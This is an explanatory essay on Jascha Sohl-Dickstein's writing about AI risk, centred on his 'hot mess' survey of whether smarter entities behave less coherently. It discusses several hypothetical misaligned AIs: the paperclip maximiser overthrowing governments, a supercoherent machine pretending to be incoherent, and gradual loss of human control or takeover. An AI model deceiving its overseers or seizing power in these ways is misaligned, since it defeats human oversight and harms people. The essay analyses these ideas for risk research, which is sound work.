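# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein on AI risk: his 2023 essays, his move to Anthropic and the "hot mess" theory

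## Who is Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, and how did he come to write about AI risk?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein is a machine-learning researcher best known for inventing diffusion models, the technique behind most AI image generators. He spent years at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and its successor Google DeepMind, then moved to the AI company Anthropic in 2024. From November 2022 he published essays on the harm that AI might do. Much writing on that subject centres on the fear that a very capable machine will relentlessly pursue the wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this is possible but unlikely, and he gives more weight to other dangers in his essays.

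### Career to 2023

Sohl-Dickstein came to machine learning from the study of the brain. On his student web page at the University of California, Berkeley, he wrote that his underlying interest was how we learn to perceive the world. Most of his projects there dealt with probabilistic models that are flexible but too hard to compute with directly, and he borrowed tools for them from statistical physics. He finished his PhD in 2012. Neurotree, a database of academic lineages, lists his thesis as "Efficient Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models". He then joined Surya Ganguli's laboratory at Stanford and worked with the online school Khan Academy.

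The diffusion paper dates from the Stanford years and addresses the same problem as the thesis. Models simple enough to calculate with could not describe rich data such as photographs, while models flexible enough to do so usually took a great deal of computation to train or to draw samples from. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) addressed this by training a model to turn noise back into data. A computer repeatedly adds a little random noise to a training image until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse this process one step at a time. This is much easier than learning to produce a whole image at once, because if each step is small enough, its reversal has the same mathematical form as the step itself. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the model only has to estimate a mean and a covariance, which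 are roughly where the slightly cleaner image lies and how uncertain that guess is. To make a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and applies the learned reversals in turn. According to freeCodeCamp's *AI Paper Review*, researchers at first overlooked the work, which later became the starting point for today's image generators.

By March 2017 he was at Google Brain, according to slides by Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2017) about the same work. A 2023 speaker biography from the machine-learning conference ICLR describes him as a senior staff research scientist there, leading a team that worked across machine learning, physics and neuroscience.

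At Google he helped to organise BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, a large collection of tests for language models. It began with ICLR's 2021 *Workshop on Enormous Language Models*, which invited participants to submit tasks instead of papers. It asked for tasks that they believed only humans could do or that large models would find very hard. Teams at Google and OpenAI committed to running their models, from tiny networks to ones with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on every task to see how scores changed with size. One of the workshop's questions was whether scaling alone would produce models that beat people at every text-based task.

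The collection grew to more than 200 tasks, according to the paper *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). It did not stay hard for long. In his August 2025 talk *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein recalled that publications were claiming superhuman results on parts of BIG-bench before its organisers had published their own paper. Researchers had picked out 23 tasks on which no model yet beat the average human rater. By February 2025, the leading models had near-perfect scores on many of those too, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025).

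Sohl-Dickstein had fears about AI before he began to write essays about them, though the record does not show when those fears began. The oldest entry in his blog's feed, from November 2022, mentions his "personal fears around AI" and promises a later post about them. A paper he co-wrote at Google Brain in 2018 contains a narrower warning. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* reports an experiment on 38 people. The researchers altered pictures to mislead image-recognition software, then showed them to the subjects for about 63 milliseconds each. In one condition, a subject might see an aeroplane, altered to look like a dog to the software, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Subjects picked the label that the researchers had aimed at more often than chance. The paper's discussion raises the possibility that someone could doctor a politician's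 photograph to make the face seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, and so affect an election. This remark in a technical paper covers only one kind of misuse and is not a general account of AI risk, but it shows that he had given the subject some thought before 2022.

### Misalignment and the paperclip example

His essays assume some vocabulary. Misalignment is an AI's behaviour departing from what its makers or users intend. It can be trivial, as when a chatbot ignores an instruction about length. The alarming version involves a superintelligence, which Sohl-Dickstein, in an essay of March 2023, describes as a machine much more intelligent than any human or human institution. (A machine only as clever as a person might also qualify, he adds, if it thought orders of magnitude faster.)

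In the standard argument, as he sketches it there, researchers will build machines as intelligent as the smartest people, then keep improving them, or the machines will improve themselves. The resulting superintelligence will be extremely effective at achieving whatever goal its training gave it. If that goal differs even slightly from what people value, the outcome will be disastrous.

The usual illustration is a paperclip company whose owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI is powerful enough, the plan that yields the most paperclips involves overthrowing governments and paving the Earth with robotic factories, even though the AI has no hostility toward people. The overthrow is an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for achieving many other goals. Control of humanity's resources would be just as useful to a machine told to make postage stamps or prove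 theorems, so the argument doesn't require a goal as silly as paperclips. But it assumes that the machine will pursue its goal very consistently, which Sohl-Dickstein came to doubt.

### The strong version of Goodhart's law

His first essay, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022), also includes a paperclip company. The owners want to be rich, but their AI-run factory maximizes the number of paperclips it makes and eventually turns the whole solar system, including the owners, into paperclips. This is the last of eight examples. The others include school testing, cash bonuses for scientific publications and the obesity epidemic, none of which requires a superintelligence.

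Each involves a proxy goal, a measurable target that people pursue in place of what they really want. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first put forward about monetary policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Sohl-Dickstein argues that if people push a proxy far enough, the real goal will end up much worse than if nobody had pursued the proxy at all. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law, and takes the idea from overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning.

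His own example is an image classifier, a model that labels pictures as cats, dogs, frogs and so on. He wants it to be accurate on a standard set of test images. Training on those images would be cheating, so he uses a different set. He also can't train directly for accuracy, because the usual training method needs a score that changes smoothly with the model's parameters, and the number of right answers doesn't. He therefore uses a smoother score related to accuracy. Both the score and the training images are proxies for what he wants. At first, the training score and test accuracy improve together. Once the model has learned what helps both, test accuracy levels off while the training score keeps rising, which is the ordinary Goodhart's law. With still more training, performance on the test images often gets worse, sometimes drastically.

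Sohl-Dickstein uses a toy experiment to explain why it gets worse instead of levelling off. Models of three sizes learn to fit a curve to the same ten points. A model with four parameters can't fit every point, so it produces a smooth approximation. A model with ten parameters has just enough to fit the points exactly, but its curve swings wildly everywhere else, so its predictions for new inputs are extremely poor. A model with 10,000 parameters passes through all ten points and stays smooth between them. The damage is greatest when a model's capacity roughly matches the difficulty of the proxy task.

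This makes the strong version less of a law than its name suggests, since a much bigger model can optimise the proxy fully and do little harm. A flawed proxy doesn't always backfire, either. *Constructing Goodhart*, a forum post on how to formalise the idea, starts from a proxy equal to the true objective plus random error, and in that case more optimisation still improves the true objective on average. According to the post, it is surprisingly hard to build a model in which a near-miss target leaves people worse off than no target at all. Sohl-Dickstein concedes part of this in his footnotes, where he says that the understanding of the causes is incomplete and still changing. The effect does occur in machine learning, but researchers only partly understand the conditions that produce it, and whether those conditions also hold in a school system or a democracy is a separate question.

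Elections are his most developed example outside machine learning. Citizens want leaders who act in their interest, and the proxy is winning the most support. He argues that when campaigns become very good at winning support, the process selects leaders whose main skill is manipulating public opinion. He gave a more specific American version in a longer September 2023 essay on the variety of AI risks. Presidential candidates need 270 electoral votes, and he argued that selecting narrowly for reaching that number rewards lying, sabotaging a rival's beneficial policies and damaging the electoral machinery. The incentive he describes is plausible, but it is unproven as an instance of the strong version. He would have to show that voters end up with worse leaders than if nobody competed for votes, and he offers no measurement of that. He calls his own examples "possibly facile".

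The remedies come from machine learning too. He considers early stopping the most effective. Engineers set aside some data that the model does not train on, measure the error on it, and halt training when that error begins to rise, even if the training score is still improving. Similarly, stock exchanges could suspend trading when volatility passes a threshold, and a press blackout in the 48 hours before a vote would freeze the information that campaigns can exploit. Another remedy is to add random noise during training, which makes it harder for a model to fit incidental details. In the same way, a teacher could give surprise tests so that students learn the subject instead of cramming. For elections, he suggests choosing at random, on voting day, between ranked-choice and first-past-the-post ballots, so that no candidate can tailor a campaign to the quirks of one system. Engineers also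 penalise extreme parameter values, and he suggests a similar penalty for lawsuits, a court fee that grows with the square of the number an organisation files. He does not vouch for all of these ideas.

His last two remedies are opposites, as one would expect from the toy experiment. One is to limit capacity, for instance by capping campaign spending or the computing power used for any AI system. The other is to increase capacity until the proxy and the goal no longer conflict. That works surprisingly well for neural networks, but he thinks it is a terrible way to treat institutions already pursuing the wrong target. He describes one of his own examples, abolishing all privacy so that everyone can trust everyone, as dystopian.

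Sohl-Dickstein expects AI to make almost every task more efficient within a short time, putting pressure on a great many proxies at once, while the same disruption weakens people's ability to cooperate on fixes. The problem can arise even with perfectly obedient AI, such as an excellent assistant working for a campaign manager. The essay quickly found readers in the field. In a post of 11 November 2022, preserved on the link-sharing site upcarta, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, praised it for applying the control of overfitting to politics, science and daily life.

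### The lesson of computational neuroscience

Sohl-Dickstein's other starting point is his disappointment with computational neuroscience, the field of his PhD, in which researchers build mathematical theories of how the brain works. In a long footnote to the March 2023 essay, he recalls the state of those theories around 2012. Very intelligent people proposed them, often with clever mathematics, and elaborated them a little more each year. Many of the theories contradicted one another, so a good number had to be wrong or irrelevant. "This didn't matter for the field," he writes, and the rival theories continued side by side. Experiments of the time recorded from a handful of neurons, or blurred together events that were close in space or time, so their data could not refute any theory of the whole brain. Theorists could still find support for almost any theory, because among enough recordings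 of half a dozen cells out of some ten billion, there was always one that fitted.

This is Sohl-Dickstein's recollection of his own field, and he adds that it is reportedly improving as laboratories record from far more neurons. He sees a similar problem in arguments about advanced AI. People often take a complex system, he argues, imagine that one part of it (usually its intelligence) has become infinite while the rest stays the same, and work out the consequences in words. He thinks this is a great thought exercise but a poor basis for confidence, because nobody can run the experiment. Without tests that could prove these fears wrong, he expects most of them to be "silently wrong", as he believes much of the neuroscience was.

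His own claims about elections and schools are open to the same complaint. In the 2022 essay he partly answers it by calling for research to connect the mathematics of overfitting to economics and political science, but he tests nothing outside machine learning. Defenders of the standard argument can also fairly reply that people cannot wait for experiments on machines that do not yet exist before addressing the danger from them. Sohl-Dickstein responds by breaking the argument into steps and looking for an assumption that researchers can test on existing minds and machines. In March 2023 he picked the assumption that greater intelligence brings a more consistent pursuit of goals.

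## Do smarter agents behave less coherently?

In his March 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein argues that smarter agents behave less coherently. He tested the idea by asking scientists he knew to rank animals, people, institutions and AI models.

### The assumption in step three

The essay divides the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival into four steps: machines reach human-level intelligence, they become superintelligent, they become extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal they have, and disaster follows if that goal is slightly wrong. Sohl-Dickstein finds the individual ideas plausible. But he thinks this forecast is about as likely as any other built on a chain of untested assumptions, and more popular than it deserves to be. In a point-by-point commentary called *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment*, Jakub Kraus replies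 that this conclusion is far too strong to draw from the difficulty of prediction alone.

Sohl-Dickstein objects more specifically to step three, the machine's extreme effectiveness. A machine could be brilliant at solving problems without using all of that ability for one goal. He argues that to take over the world on the way to some other goal, it would also have to pursue that goal single-mindedly. He calls this supercoherence, which he defines as behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or human institution. On his graph of intelligence against coherence, a thermostat is unintelligent but supercoherent. In the standard story, superintelligence is assumed to be high on both. He credits Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, with a fuller discussion of this assumption.

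His main reason for doubting it is human behavior. People are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they hold inconsistent goals, change them over time and constantly sabotage themselves. He sees no clear sign that cleverer people are more consistent than others. Language models gave him a similar impression in 2023. When one behaved unexpectedly, it was doing something poorly thought out, and almost never pursuing a clear goal of its own instead of its instructions. Its behavior could change with small changes to the wording of the prompt or to the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in a model's output). He also argues that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. Acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and therefore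 more complex.

Sohl-Dickstein argues in a footnote that training does not automatically make a model coherent, even though it usually optimises a definite score. After training, people use the model for tasks that the score never covered. A language model, for example, first learns to predict text, which is unlike almost everything that people later ask it to do. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error, there is usually no single fixed objective even during training. The system often learns from stale data that earlier versions of it generated, and it usually consists of several interacting models, such as an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how good they are.

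Sohl-Dickstein instead proposes the hot mess theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, or "getting smarter makes you a hotter mess". If it is right, an advanced AI that goes wrong will mostly do things that serve no consistent purpose. He compares the dangers to industrial accidents or misinformation, and expects them to be less surprising than those from a supercoherent machine. A supercoherent machine with a subtly wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with human interests, whereas an incoherent machine would be obviously unreliable at every stage of its development. Kraus is sceptical of this, because a very clever supercoherent machine could pretend to be incoherent.

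### The survey

Neither intelligence nor coherence has an accepted objective measure. Sohl-Dickstein reasoned that the argument for existential risk relies on the same vague words, so he could fairly test it with people's judgements. He recruited 14 scientists from among his peers. All had a PhD or were working towards one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or, most often, both.

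Four of them drew up lists. One listed well-known machine-learning models, one non-human organisms, one well-known people, and one institutions such as companies, governments and non-profits. This produced 60 entities. Five people then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. (One of the five had also drawn up the list of organisms, which is why there were 14 subjects and not 15.)

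The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" The instructions explained that this meant capability and not competence, and asked raters to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used its intelligence. The second group received one question in three phrasings, which he hoped would make it less ambiguous:

- how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function", which is a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is;
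- how well its behaviour matched "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals";
- how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

For machine-learning models, the raters were to consider behaviour on the tasks that people use them for, and not behaviour during training.

Sohl-Dickstein took several precautions against bias. He shuffled the list of entities for each rater and did not tell the subjects his hypothesis. The subjects supplied the entities, so he could not pick ones that suited his hypothesis. No one rated both qualities, so raters had no reason to think about how the two were related. He promised to keep the ranked people anonymous so that raters would be honest, although he revealed that Elon Musk was one of them. The list of people also included fictional characters. Before sorting began, he committed to analysing these separately because invented people might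 not show real-world correlations. Their rankings proved too noisy to interpret.

He then averaged each entity's rank across the raters and plotted intelligence against coherence. The correlation was negative for living creatures (including humans), institutions and machine-learning models. Kraus describes it as strong for creatures and models and moderate for institutions. The evidence on humans alone is weaker. The scientist who listed them was uncomfortable naming anyone seen as unusually stupid, so the list includes only people of about average intelligence or above. Sohl-Dickstein says the trend holds for humans too, but a commenter on the forum LessWrong looked at them separately and thought they gave the theory little support.

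The relationship between judged intelligence and coherence differed among living creatures, AI models and institutions. At the same judged intelligence, raters considered the models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this, since greater intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to survive and reproduce. He also considers whether companies might really be smarter or more coherent than individuals, because their internal rules direct many people towards one goal. If so, he writes, work on large AI systems should perhaps focus more on getting many models to work together and less on making each one more powerful.

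The offsets could also be an artefact of comparing things that have little in common. At least one rater rated every institution as more intelligent than every individual human, because institutions are made of humans and the rater saw no other way to compare them. According to a LessWrong commenter who went through the results, only two of the five raters judged GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to be more intelligent than an oak tree.

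The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed wildly. The negative trend is larger than the standard errors, so Sohl-Dickstein considers it robust to the disagreement. But he concedes that the raters may have understood the question in different ways. That is a serious weakness, because averaging reduces random noise but doesn't correct for raters answering different questions.

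The survey's main limitation is that it measured people's judgements of coherence, not how consistently entities such as ants or governments actually pursued goals. Anthropic's later summary reflects this by describing the finding as one about how coherent smarter entities are "subjectively judged" to be. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot by a small group with similar backgrounds and describes its results as suggestive. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted part of the essay under the title *Are smarter entities more coherent?* and called it "speculative but interesting".

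### What the raters may have been judging

Several critics suspect that the raters mistook simple behaviour for coherent behaviour. Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher who praised the essay for making a concrete claim and offering evidence, pointed out that a ball rolling downhill can be described as minimising its potential energy. Simple behaviour is easy to describe as the pursuit of one goal, even where there is no goal. Another LessWrong commenter imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree will not pull the lever when it is thirsty, and it seems coherent only because a simple description predicts what it does. A rat's behaviour is harder to describe because the rat might learn to use the lever.

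Sohl-Dickstein anticipated part of this. He writes that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones, but they seem less coherent because people understand fewer of their actions. The problem would be worse with a superintelligence, whose plans people might not be able to follow at all.

The three phrasings of the coherence question add to the difficulty. One commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 critique of later work on the theory, argues that they describe different things. The phrasings about utility functions and consistent goals suggest an agent that wants something specific and well defined. The one about self-undermining behaviour concerns internal conflict, such as repeatedly making and abandoning the same commitment. A person who pursues many unrelated projects with great skill would score badly on the first two and well on the third.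 If the raters were mainly thinking about specific goals, they found only that smarter entities have more complicated ones, which is unsurprising and no reason to think that they pursue those goals badly. Another commenter defends the raters, arguing that they picked up something real about how well an entity's parts work together. He would probably agree that Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable.

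The choice of examples may have created the correlation among institutions. Suppose that an institution becomes famous by being either very intelligent or very coherent. People writing a list won't think of institutions that are neither, so any incoherent institution they include will tend to be intelligent. The two qualities will then appear opposed even if they are unrelated among institutions in general. The LessWrong commenter who raised this did not think it explained the results for plants and animals. It might affect the other lists, though, since the instructions asked for well-known people and well-known models.

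Sohl-Dickstein suggested improving the experiment by recruiting a broader group, varying the definition of coherence to see how the results change, and replacing the sorting of long lists with simple comparisons, such as whether an ostrich or an ant is smarter. He would have preferred to replace opinions with measurements. For intelligence, he suggested the computing power used to train a model, an animal's brain size relative to its body, or a person's IQ. Coherence is harder to measure. For a model, researchers could check how much its performance changes after a slight change to the task or the random seed. For an animal or a company, they could estimate what share of a scarce resource, such as food or money, goes to activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction or to the company's mission. That estimate would still require judgement, because it is unclear whether an animal's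 play or a charity's fundraising should count as wasted effort. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) later took up the idea of measuring models directly.

### How coherent does a dangerous machine have to be?

Even if the raters were right, a less coherent machine could be more dangerous than a coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges this possibility and gives a rough formula for it:

effective capability = total capability × the fraction of it applied coherently

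A machine with a capability of 10 and a coherence of 0.5 has an effective capability of 5. If its successor has a capability of 100 but a coherence of only 0.2, its effective capability is 20, so it is four times as effective despite being much less coherent. The successor would be less effective than the first machine only if its coherence were below 0.05, more than a tenfold drop. In general, greater intelligence makes an agent less effective only if coherence falls by a larger factor than capability rises.

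The survey cannot show whether that happens, because it collected only rankings. A ranking shows which of two entities seemed less coherent, but not by how much. Sohl-Dickstein says researchers can and should measure effective capability by experiment.

One LessWrong commenter suggested taking the classic arguments about AI risk and replacing "intelligence" with the product of intelligence and coherence. He thinks the arguments still hold, because developers want AIs that get things done, which requires both qualities, so they train for both. An AI too incoherent to take over the world would also struggle to compete commercially with more coherent ones. This is a good reason to doubt that a trend among animals and institutions will carry over to AI. A reader of Kraus's notes similarly objected that AI develops in a very different way from humans and animals. Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the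 trend could break down. Sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organisations with a mission. He writes that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, that would be a warning sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, thought that the argument would fail even if the trend were real. He rewrote the essay's opening from the point of view of amoebas, who worry that a human whose job is to maximise food production will wipe them out with bleach and cover the Earth in crops. They then reassure themselves that smarter organisms are less coherent, so a human is unlikely to pursue a misaligned goal. The amoebas' greater consistency does not protect them, because real people kill amoebas all the time, on purpose and by accident,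 often without noticing, as when they pour cleaning fluid down a drain.

Gwern's parody undermines Sohl-Dickstein's comparison with industrial accidents. The size of an accident depends on the power of whoever causes it, and if the gap in power is large enough, the weaker party may not survive. But the parody is not enough to refute the essay, contrary to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Gwern reads the essay as assuming that only a more coherent agent can harm another, which Sohl-Dickstein does not claim. Sohl-Dickstein says that incoherent AI is risky too, and he supports work on alignment.

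Gwern also considers a more modest version of the claim, that incoherence makes a powerful agent somewhat less dangerous than its power alone would suggest. He argues that anyone defending this version would have to say how much less dangerous, and show that existing estimates of an AI's power don't already include the effect. Any realistic test of what a system can do, he reasons, will reflect its incoherence.

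Langosco proposed asking how much influence a system has over its environment instead of how coherent it is. Humans, even if they are a hot mess, build roads and helicopters, which would almost never arise by chance, and no other animal has nearly as much influence. He considers a system dangerous, however messy its motives, if it is good enough at bringing about outcomes and people cannot choose which ones.

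Kraus makes a similar point with the US Congress, which the raters judged to be among the least coherent organisations on the list. He expects that Congress, or a random person, would still pursue instrumental goals effectively if given the power to achieve almost anything. If so, an agent needs to be only somewhat coherent to seek power or resources. Other critics agree that human levels of coherence would be enough for an AI takeover, and several deny that most alignment researchers assume anything more.

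This is the most important objection because it does not depend on the quality of the survey. Sohl-Dickstein's argument counts against a machine that puts one fixed goal above everything else, as in the paperclip story. It is much less relevant to machines that are as inconsistent as people but far more powerful. Kraus reports that Sohl-Dickstein himself, in a Twitter discussion after the essay came out, called losing control of a collection of hot messes a worryingly plausible risk.

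## Which AI dangers worry him most, and what is known of his move to Anthropic?

In September 2023, six months after the hot mess essay, Sohl-Dickstein listed his top fears about AI in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*. They are targeted manipulation of people, autonomous weapons, massive job loss, AI-enabled surveillance and subjugation, widespread failure of the mechanisms society relies on, extreme concentration of power, and loss of human control. He discusses a superintelligence with the wrong goal separately and does not include it among the seven. He expects AI to do far more good than harm.

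### Choosing which risks to work on

All seven fears concern the future. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the harms AI already causes, such as racially biased advice on criminal sentences, are important, but he leaves them aside because researchers already give them more attention.

He warns readers not to treat his fears as competing forecasts. He expects AI to have many profound effects at once, so a country might face mass unemployment at the same time as a flood of personalised propaganda. To decide which risk to work on, he suggests asking about four things:

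- probability: how likely the events leading to the harm are;
- severity: how much harm they would do;
- cascading consequences: whether the harm would leave society less able to handle later AI risks;
- comparative advantage: whether the person asking has unusual skills or resources for dealing with this risk.

He doesn't score his own fears on these questions, so he never ranks the seven. He is happy that people with different values will disagree about severity, because he expects better results if different groups work on different risks. His advantage is in engineering, so most of his proposals are technical, and he asks people from other fields to work on the rest.

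He expects AI to take over most of the work people now do, though he can't say in what order. Five years earlier, he would have guessed that making art to a customer's description would be among the last tasks AI took over, but it was among the first. He mentions a universal basic income as one remedy. Researchers can also favour projects that make workers more useful over projects that compete with them, although nearly every project does some of both.

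Autonomous weapons worry him partly because nobody may be able to prove who sent them. A country that invades with robots also loses no soldiers, which could make its citizens more willing to accept war. AI could also help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, so he wants developers to build in safeguards throughout a model's training instead of adding them at the end.

He fears that a government could use AI to monitor every message, camera and microphone and predict what each citizen was likely to do. Democracies would be tempted too, since the same data could help prevent domestic abuse or track disease. But whoever controlled the system could see any movement for political change as it formed. One of his remedies is for the United States to offer jobs to all AI researchers in oppressive regimes. His fear that social mechanisms could fail extends the argument of his Goodhart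 essay to many institutions at once.

### Targeted manipulation

Sohl-Dickstein begins with Twitter, which can keep him scrolling for hours with little to show for it, even though its machine-learning models, which he calls primitive, only select from existing posts. Future AI could generate new text, sound and video tailored to one person, based on everything they have done online. He asks readers to recall the sudden, breathless attraction they may have felt on meeting someone, then imagine every website they open showing them a person who has this effect and recommends a soft drink.

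He expects the social effects to be far stronger than those of current online manipulation, and different in kind. If people's opinions depend on whoever supplies their media, the truth will have less and less influence on what a democracy decides. Some media might be as addictive as hard drugs. Only privileged people might be able to protect themselves, which would widen class divisions.

The experimental evidence supports only a small part of this. Sohl-Dickstein cites a study led by his colleague Gamaleldin Elsayed, which followed up a 2018 paper on altered pictures that Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote. The study found that changes designed to fool image-recognition software also bias what people see, even when almost imperceptible. Slightly biasing how someone sees a picture is very different from controlling their vote, so the larger fear rests mainly on extrapolation from today's apps.

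He proposes laws against media that have abnormal effects on behaviour, and suggests that Apple and Google ban apps that have such effects. He admits that the ban would be difficult, because it would cover very addictive apps, which companies have an incentive to keep. He also wants researchers to measure how a model's power to influence people grows with its size and with the data it has about them. Those measurements would also be useful to manipulators, so his warning about weapons, that researchers should be extremely cautious with work that has harmful uses, seems to apply here too.

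Another of his ideas is a protective filter, a model that rewrites what a person reads or sees to remove manipulation but keep the information. In his August 2025 talk, Sohl-Dickstein said that at some point it will probably be unsafe for people to browse the web with their own eyes, and that they will have an AI agent do it for them. The company behind such an agent would decide what counts as manipulation, and would gain some of the influence its users were trying to escape.

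### Concentration of power

If a small group controls the most advanced AI, its members' quirks, selfish interests and internal politics could affect everyone else. Sohl-Dickstein's examples of such groups are the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and China. Even if more people had access, large differences in that access would still lead to large differences in wealth and quality of life.

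He makes three technical suggestions and sees a drawback in each. Developers could release their models openly, but people who would misuse the models would get them too, and he says he has no idea whether open release is a good policy in general. Engineers could make AI cheap enough for the whole world to use, but that would increase many of the other risks on his list. Researchers could try to work for "the most responsible organizations", and for ones that add to the number of responsible developers, so that the race has more than one winner, but having more organisations at the frontier brings its own risks.

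By 2025 Sohl-Dickstein also favored a tax on the tokens, or small pieces of text, that models generate, with the proceeds going to the public. Asked in the talk whether AI companies could pay for a basic income, he said he preferred the tax because a company that gave away all its money would soon lose its lead if its rivals kept theirs. He would probably exempt the tokens in which a model reasons before it answers, since taxing those would encourage companies to compress the reasoning until nobody could interpret it. He thought Anthropic would support such a tax but said he couldn't speak for the company. He also wanted laws requiring companies to test whether their models could assist with biological or cyber attacks, and to publish the results along with their precautions.

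### Losing control by degrees

Sohl-Dickstein fears a gradual process that he calls loss of human control. In this scenario, AI becomes better and cheaper than people at making decisions, so people hand over more and more of them. AIs staff companies and government agencies, negotiate trade agreements with one another, recommend prison sentences and choose the candidates most likely to win elections. Each step may be sensible, but AIs end up running society, and humans can do nothing if it moves in a bad direction.

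None of this requires a supercoherent machine, or even a disobedient one, so his doubts about the paperclip story don't apply. He isn't sure that the result would be a dystopia. He writes that it could be good for humanity in many ways, but he values human agency and would be sorry to lose it.

The law could require people to take part in a wide range of decisions. He expects that these roles would feel like silly jobs, and that a country that insisted on them might fall behind economically. Another remedy is to align AIs with the values of society as a whole instead of those of individuals. To show how hard this would be, he asks the reader to list values that everyone accepts. Finally, he suggests making humans smarter or more effective so that they stay relevant.

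### Why he gives misaligned superintelligence less weight

Sohl-Dickstein thinks that a disaster caused by a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal is unlikely but could be severe. He considers it unlikely because of the hot mess theory, but still takes the danger seriously because of its potential severity. He thinks this risk is popular among technical people because it is the only AI risk that seems solvable by thinking hard and doing good research, while the others are at least as much social and political.

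He offers no evidence for this account of his colleagues' motives, and they could have a simpler reason. Human extinction would be permanent, so even a small chance of it could outweigh a more likely but recoverable harm. His own questions don't clearly favour the other risks either, because machine-learning researchers have a comparative advantage on problems that technical work could solve.

His doubts about that one route to catastrophe do not make him confident that humanity will survive. In a footnote to the March 2023 essay, Sohl-Dickstein lists other existential risks that seem to him at least as plausible:

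- In a world war, every side uses AI to attack the others' civilians with weapons such as plagues and robots, until everyone is dead.
- Terrorists use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction.
- A powerful state asks a well-aligned superintelligence to make everyone in the world compliant forever.
- Personalised media become so absorbing that people no longer bother to eat or look after their children.
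- AIs outcompete people at every kind of paid work. People live on their savings for a while, then die when they can't afford food and shelter.
- One company wins the race to AGI, and its leaders' interests and failings determine the whole future.

In several of these scenarios, the AI does what its owners want. Research that made AI more obedient would not prevent those scenarios, and it would give the powerful state the means to act. The scenarios also depend on long chains of untested assumptions, which is his criticism of the misalignment story. He does not call any of them likely, and he says utopia and muddling through are also plausible.

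In the September essay, Sohl-Dickstein argues that people who care most about extinction must also work on intermediate risks. These harms would come sooner and would not end civilisation, but they would weaken society's ability to respond to larger ones and make it hard to agree on how to control a superintelligence. His examples include war, fascism, widespread addiction and unreliable supplies of food and electricity. He also warns that people might blame AI developers and attack them, and points to what happened to educated elites under the Khmer Rouge and in China's Cultural Revolution.

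This is a good argument for working on both kinds of risk, since a treaty or a safety law needs functioning governments. It is a weaker argument for dealing with one before the other, because there will be no time to do that if superintelligence arrives soon after the first disruptions.

### The move to Anthropic

Sohl-Dickstein joined Anthropic in 2024, but his reasons are not on record and the month is uncertain. ICLR listed him at Google in 2023. In February 2024 he published a solo paper, *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, which gives a personal email address and no employer. He may have been between jobs, or he may equally have treated the paper as a private project, since he describes it as particularly fun and credits his daughter with inspiring it. By August 2025, the host of his talk had introduced him as a research scientist at Anthropic.

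In 2023 he advised working for the most responsible organisations, which is relevant to his move but doesn't explain it. He didn't say which organisations he considered responsible, and he named Anthropic's leadership among the small groups that might come to hold too much power. He also named Alphabet, his employer at the time.

In September 2025 he said that he had mostly stopped academic research because he could not stay on the sidelines. This is consistent with his entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp, which lists no papers for 2025. His remark does not explain why he chose Anthropic over another AI company.

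### His forecasts in 2025

By then Sohl-Dickstein expected AGI much sooner. In the September 2023 essay he had guessed that broadly human-level AI was more than 4 but less than 40 years away, or between 2027 and 2063. In his August 2025 talk he suggested that machines would be able to do his audience's intellectual work in "2 to 5-ish years", or between 2027 and about 2030. His earliest date had hardly changed, but his latest was now about 30 years sooner.

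He based this partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, then found the length of task that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. That length, called the model's time horizon, was doubling about every seven months. Sohl-Dickstein extrapolated the trend and predicted that by early 2027 a model would have a 50% chance of completing a full day's intellectual work. A higher success rate might take until 2028.

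The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach about eight hours after three doublings, in December 2026.

Models reached that point sooner than he forecast, at least for software. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months. His forecast was about intellectual labour in general, and METR's tasks cover only part of that.

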